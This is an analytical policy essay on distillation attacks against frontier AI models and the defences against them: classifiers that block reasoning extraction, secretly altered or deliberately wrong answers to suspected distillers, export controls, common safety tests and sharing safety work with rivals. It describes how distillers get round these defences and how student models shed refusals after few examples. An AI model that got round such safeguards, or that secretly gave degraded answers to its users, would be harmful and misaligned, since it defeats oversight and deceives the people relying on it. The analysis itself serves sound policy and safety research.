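Anthropic has also added a classifier that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, said early evidence suggested a cut of around 90 to 99 percent in the data distillers harvest. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) put it more precisely, saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". The claim therefore concerns reasoning traces, and distillers may still be able to collect plenty of ordinary answers. Anthropic also can't count what it fails to detect, so the true reduction could be smaller.

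Blocking 99% of traces can still leave enough to be useful. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over three months. If every exchange had included a full trace and Anthropic had blocked 99% of the traces, about 1.5 million would remain, nearly twice as many examples as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that later reinforcement learning can undo the effect of some defences.

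### What the defences cost ordinary users

Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which means it wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. Even at that low rate, many of the blocked requests could be legitimate if distillation is rare. Suppose 1% of a million requests are attempts to extract reasoning and the classifier catches 90% of them. It would correctly block 9,000 requests and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, wrongly block 990, so about a tenth of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so some customers pay for legitimate requests that were wrongly blocked.

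The new rules also affect developers whose software legitimately rewrites earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation. They must change the software or let Anthropic discard the affected reasoning, which can make Claude use many more tokens. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose usage amounted to trillions of tokens.

These measures may also hinder research. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that academics and other outsiders commonly distil major companies' models as part of their research. Experiments on what a student model inherits from its teacher require the teacher's answers, and preferably its reasoning. If researchers can get these only from open-weight models, they will know less about what student models inherit from Claude or GPT.

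### What a smaller haul does to the student

A student model usually needs many good examples to learn advanced programming, but it can lose most of its refusals after very few, as Llama 3.1 did after 100. If a laboratory could collect only 10,000 answers from Claude instead of a million, its model would learn much less programming but might lose nearly as many refusals.

Collecting fewer answers from US models could still make the copy less dangerous by making it less capable. Anthropic wrote in October that Z.ai had distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. If those models' answers contributed to GLM-5.3's hacking skill, blocking them should have made it worse at hacking, regardless of any effect on its refusals. The size of that reduction is uncertain because Z.ai also trained the model in its own practice environments.

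Training a student model on less of Claude's output probably also weakens the tendencies it inherits. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that more data from a teacher can make its hidden traits easier to recover. Limiting the data would then reduce how much the student inherits of both Claude's caution and its faults. Hiding Claude's reasoning traces might reduce the student's caution more than hiding the same amount of other text, because a trace can show Claude considering a risk that its final answer never mentions. No known experiment has compared the safety of students trained on full traces, summaries and final answers alone.

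A distiller's next choice of teacher may matter more than the amount of data. Z.ai gave up on Fable and moved to models with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic warns that others will do the same unless the whole industry adopts similar defences. A less protected teacher may answer dangerous requests that Fable would have blocked, and it may also have worse tendencies. When Tang and Yen gave student models a choice of tools, one of them openly harmful, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose the harmful tool more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher.

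Some distillers could instead buy conversations that other people have had with Claude. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this method as much harder to stop. It might help safety a little if the distillers keep the refusals in the conversations.

### Answers altered to spoil the copy

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI takes a more aggressive approach, recommending that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the suggested changes: shallower reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, and variations in style. Companies would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, but not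 the suspected distillers, who could work around them if they knew.

A teacher model's answers can be correct and still train a student model poorly. If the teacher skips steps, the student sees the result without learning how to reach it. If the style changes erratically, the student uses some of its training to learn the style. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that mixing styles lowered students' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and that an older paraphrasing program failed to repair the data.

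Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, work out how a teacher should change its answers if it wants to help a student as little as possible while staying close to its normal behaviour. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the normal teacher gives answer *y*, and let *v*(*y*) measure how much that answer would help a student. The altered teacher should give the answer with a probability proportional to

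*p*(*y*) · e^(−*λv*(*y*))

where a larger *λ* means a stronger defence. Suppose the teacher normally gives a detailed explanation 80% of the time, with *v* = 2, and a brief one 20% of the time, with *v* = 0. At *λ* = 1, the detailed explanation's share falls to about 35%.

The researchers built a version of this defence that slows the teacher less. On GSM8K, the teacher took about 1.6 times as long to answer, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative. But they also found that such defences work less well than tests suggest, because tests usually assume that the distiller gives every answer equal weight in training. Against leading defences, students trained with more weight on the most useful answers were about 50% more accurate.

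A company could also deliberately give some wrong answers. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of a teacher's correct answers with plausible mistakes. Unless the company can tell distillers from everyone else, its ordinary customers get the same share of mistakes. Few companies would accept that, and Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% relative drop in the teacher's performance would probably be too much. The agencies' suggestions, as SecureWorld describes them, do not include giving wrong answers.

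### Who else gets the altered answers

Millions of people may use a student model after its release, some of them in hospitals or power companies. If training on altered answers had made the model unreliable, those users would bear the consequences along with the developer.

Shallow reasoning is a particular concern for agents. Dang and colleagues' control student, trained on short plans that went straight to one action, took destructive actions more often than the original model did, although its teacher had learned only reversible actions. The experiment used one small Llama model and did not test anti-distillation, but it is a reason to check whether shallower answers teach a student to act before inspecting its environment.

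Training a student model on deliberate mistakes could do broader damage. *DistillGuard* produces these mistakes by prompting the teacher model to solve the problem but arrive at the wrong answer. Training on insecure code has sometimes made models misbehave on unrelated subjects, and it is an open question whether training on deliberate mistakes would make a student less honest in general.

The student's developer will probably notice some of this damage. The agencies say the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of the answers they collect, and a laboratory that sees its model get worse at mathematics can throw out the bad data. But Z.ai and Moonshot publish far more tests of ability than of safety. If they also test ability more thoroughly in private, damage to the model's caution is more likely to go unnoticed until release than damage to its abilities.

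The published tests of these defences mostly measure performance in mathematics, and no known test measures how altered answers affect a student model's refusals, resistance to hijacking or avoidance of harm. The agencies recommended the practice to the whole American industry without publishing evidence of its effect on these properties. A small test would be cheap. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same questions, one with altered answers and one with normal answers, then run the same safety tests on both.

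Innocent customers of the original model could also get worse answers without knowing it, whereas with an outright block they would at least know something was wrong. In *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, Paganini (2026) lists some of the signs the agencies want companies to look for, such as shared accounts and use around the clock, and warns that a business with many developers could show them too. An independent safety researcher who sends thousands of variations of one prompt could also show such signs. The advice to inform researchers only helps if the company knows who they are. Otherwise, a researcher might publish a safety score for an altered version of Claude that few customers see.

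A company could, in principle, alter its model's answers to make copies safer. Allouah and colleagues' formula works for any definition of *v*, so a defender could suppress text that teaches hacking and leave text that teaches caution. But secretly shaping a rival's model is uncomfortably close to sabotaging it, and Chinese developers would have no reason to believe the changes were benevolent. The approach also might not work well, since Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding teacher made a student more cautious in its own decisions but also more willing to fulfil harmful requests.

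### How controls could buy time for safety

Supporters of controls can cite a delay that helped defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues' comparison, selected defenders had Mythos Preview for about four months before an open-weight model caught up, and they used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities. A few more months would have let them find more and given software companies longer to fix them. Anthropic caused this delay by withholding the model, but a chip shortage at Z.ai may have lengthened it.

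Chip controls also make defences against distillation more effective. A laboratory that can't get Claude's answers has to replace them with its own experiments and reinforcement learning, which need computing power. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a report by the Washington think tank IAPS, cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. A rival with far fewer chips cannot easily repeat that work. In April, Michael Kratsios of the White House argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

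This argument makes quite a strong case that the measures delay copying, but a weaker one that they improve safety. The extra months improve safety only if someone uses them to build safeguards or protect the systems a model could attack. Anthropic used its delay to strengthen Fable 5's safeguards. But according to the Future of Life Institute, leading American companies have weakened their promises to pause dangerous development. They could use a longer lead to build more capable models, which others would then copy.

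### How controls could encourage copying and isolation

The opposing argument is that a shortage of chips makes it more attractive for a laboratory to train on Claude's answers, which cost little compared with the computing power it needs for its own research. The shortage might also lead a laboratory to use less computing power for classifiers that check every conversation, or for long safety tests before a release, much as Ruzic expects scarcity to make adversaries' weapons more lethal.

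A shortage of chips may also encourage Chinese developers to publish their weights. A company without enough chips to serve customers around the world can still win them by letting others run its model, but its own screening and monitoring won't cover those copies. The shortage can't be the only reason developers publish weights, because Meta published Llama when it had plenty of chips.

The timing of the distillation campaigns casts some doubt on the claim that export controls cause copying. The United States relaxed its policy on some chips for China in January 2026, and the largest campaigns that Anthropic has described came later that year. That may be because few of the newly permitted chips had arrived by then, or because Anthropic had become better at finding distillers. But Thinking Machines, an American laboratory that faces no chip controls, also used a rival's model to prepare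 its own. Copying is cheap enough to attract almost anyone. The controls may make Chinese laboratories depend on it more, but lifting them would probably not end it.

Controls on models can obstruct safety work more directly. The June order left the cyberdefenders who were using Mythos 5 without it for two weeks.

Evidence on whether controls have cut contacts between safety researchers is harder to find. The Commerce Department has put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. An American company would therefore need legal advice, and perhaps a licence, before giving Z.ai unpublished technical help, even to fix a dangerous fault. China is not a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which the United States and nine other governments share testing methods.

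Some contacts have survived elsewhere. The expert panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, includes a representative nominated by China. The panel gives technical comments and does not endorse policies, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to take part. But a few experts commenting on one report are cooperating much less than two laboratories that compare jailbreaks. There is also no record of the conversations that lawyers or officials discouraged.

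### Tests, restrictions and sanctions

Governments could also act on the finished models or on the companies that make them. The table lists the latest known status of the main American proposals, most of which were still far from becoming binding.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Common safety tests for all models | Proposed in August 2026. The government could issue voluntary guidelines under existing law |
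| Excluding Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended by two House committee chairs in November 2026, not law |
| Barring American companies from hosting Chinese models | Possible under existing Commerce Department powers, which had not been used for this by August 2026 |
| Sanctions on companies that distil without permission | Threatened by the Treasury in summer 2026 |
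| AI Overwatch Act and Chip Security Act, to tighten chip controls | Pending in Congress in August 2026 |

Of these, common tests have the best chance of making the copies themselves safer. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes one standard for every model, American or foreign, open or closed, covering risks such as jailbreaks, agent hijacking and backdoors. A laboratory whose model lost refusals during distillation could pass by restoring them afterwards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, cannot make its guidelines binding. However, its rules for protecting sensitive government information also began as guidance and later became a condition of defence contracts. The article estimates that a robust testing programme would cost $60 million a year.

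The proposed standard would also measure whether a model's answers agree with the Chinese Communist Party. This matters to people who rely on the model for news or history, but including it could weaken developers' incentive to improve everything else. If a model fails the American standard because its answers follow Chinese censorship law, its developer gains little by fixing its answers about weapons. Reporting censorship and misuse results separately would avoid this. Testers would also need to specify whether the results cover the weights alone or a particular host's service. Microsoft, for example, tells customers that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the risk assessment to them.

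Restrictions on Chinese models would not affect weights that people have already downloaded, but they could still protect a power company from a model that is easy to hijack. The House chairs' report, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), also recommends building up American open models so that companies have an alternative. Just Security cites a 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and a 2025 rule on Chinese technology in connected cars as precedents for the Commerce Department. A rule that admits any model that passes a test gives developers a reason to pass it, whereas a ban on named companies excludes them however safe their next model is.

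Sanctions would punish a laboratory for how it got its training data, whether or not its model is safe. They might deter some distillation, but a company already under sanctions has less to lose by ignoring American views on safeguards. American companies could also sue, but LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks a trade-secret claim over distillation is very unlikely to succeed under current law. Using fake identities or other means to get around access limits, as Anthropic describes, could support a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though a judgment against a company in Beijing may be hard to enforce.

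In April, the White House promised to share information about distillation and help companies coordinate against it. Lawfare, a national security publication, found this promise underwhelming. The September advisory went further and included a request that AI companies, cloud providers and relays compare their records. SecureWorld notes that the advisory did not specify who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have.

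China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures if the United States acts on its accusations, but has not said what they would be. No specific Chinese response to the idea of common tests is known.

### Giving safety work to rivals

American companies could also help their rivals make safer models. The argument is much the same as the one for describing permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, to the Soviet Union, because a safeguard on one side's weapons can protect both sides. A Chinese model that refuses to help a terrorist protects Americans too, and once its weights are public, no American company can add that refusal to every downloaded copy.

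Published methods are the easiest to share, since US export controls generally do not cover published information. Anyone can read how deliberative alignment works or download a classifier. Private help to a company on the Entity List is legally riskier. It could also reveal more than intended, because a collection of successful jailbreaks that helps train a model to resist them can also be used to attack other models.

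Data meant to make a model safer can make it less safe. Zhang and colleagues found this when they trained student models on o1-mini's responses to jailbreak prompts. They suggest that a student can magnify undiscovered weaknesses in its teacher. A company that gave Z.ai only its refusal data might therefore make Z.ai's next model less safe. It would do better to share the training method and a set of tests, so that Z.ai could check its own model before releasing the weights. Z.ai could run those tests without giving its weights to anyone, which might make the offer easier to accept than an American inspection.
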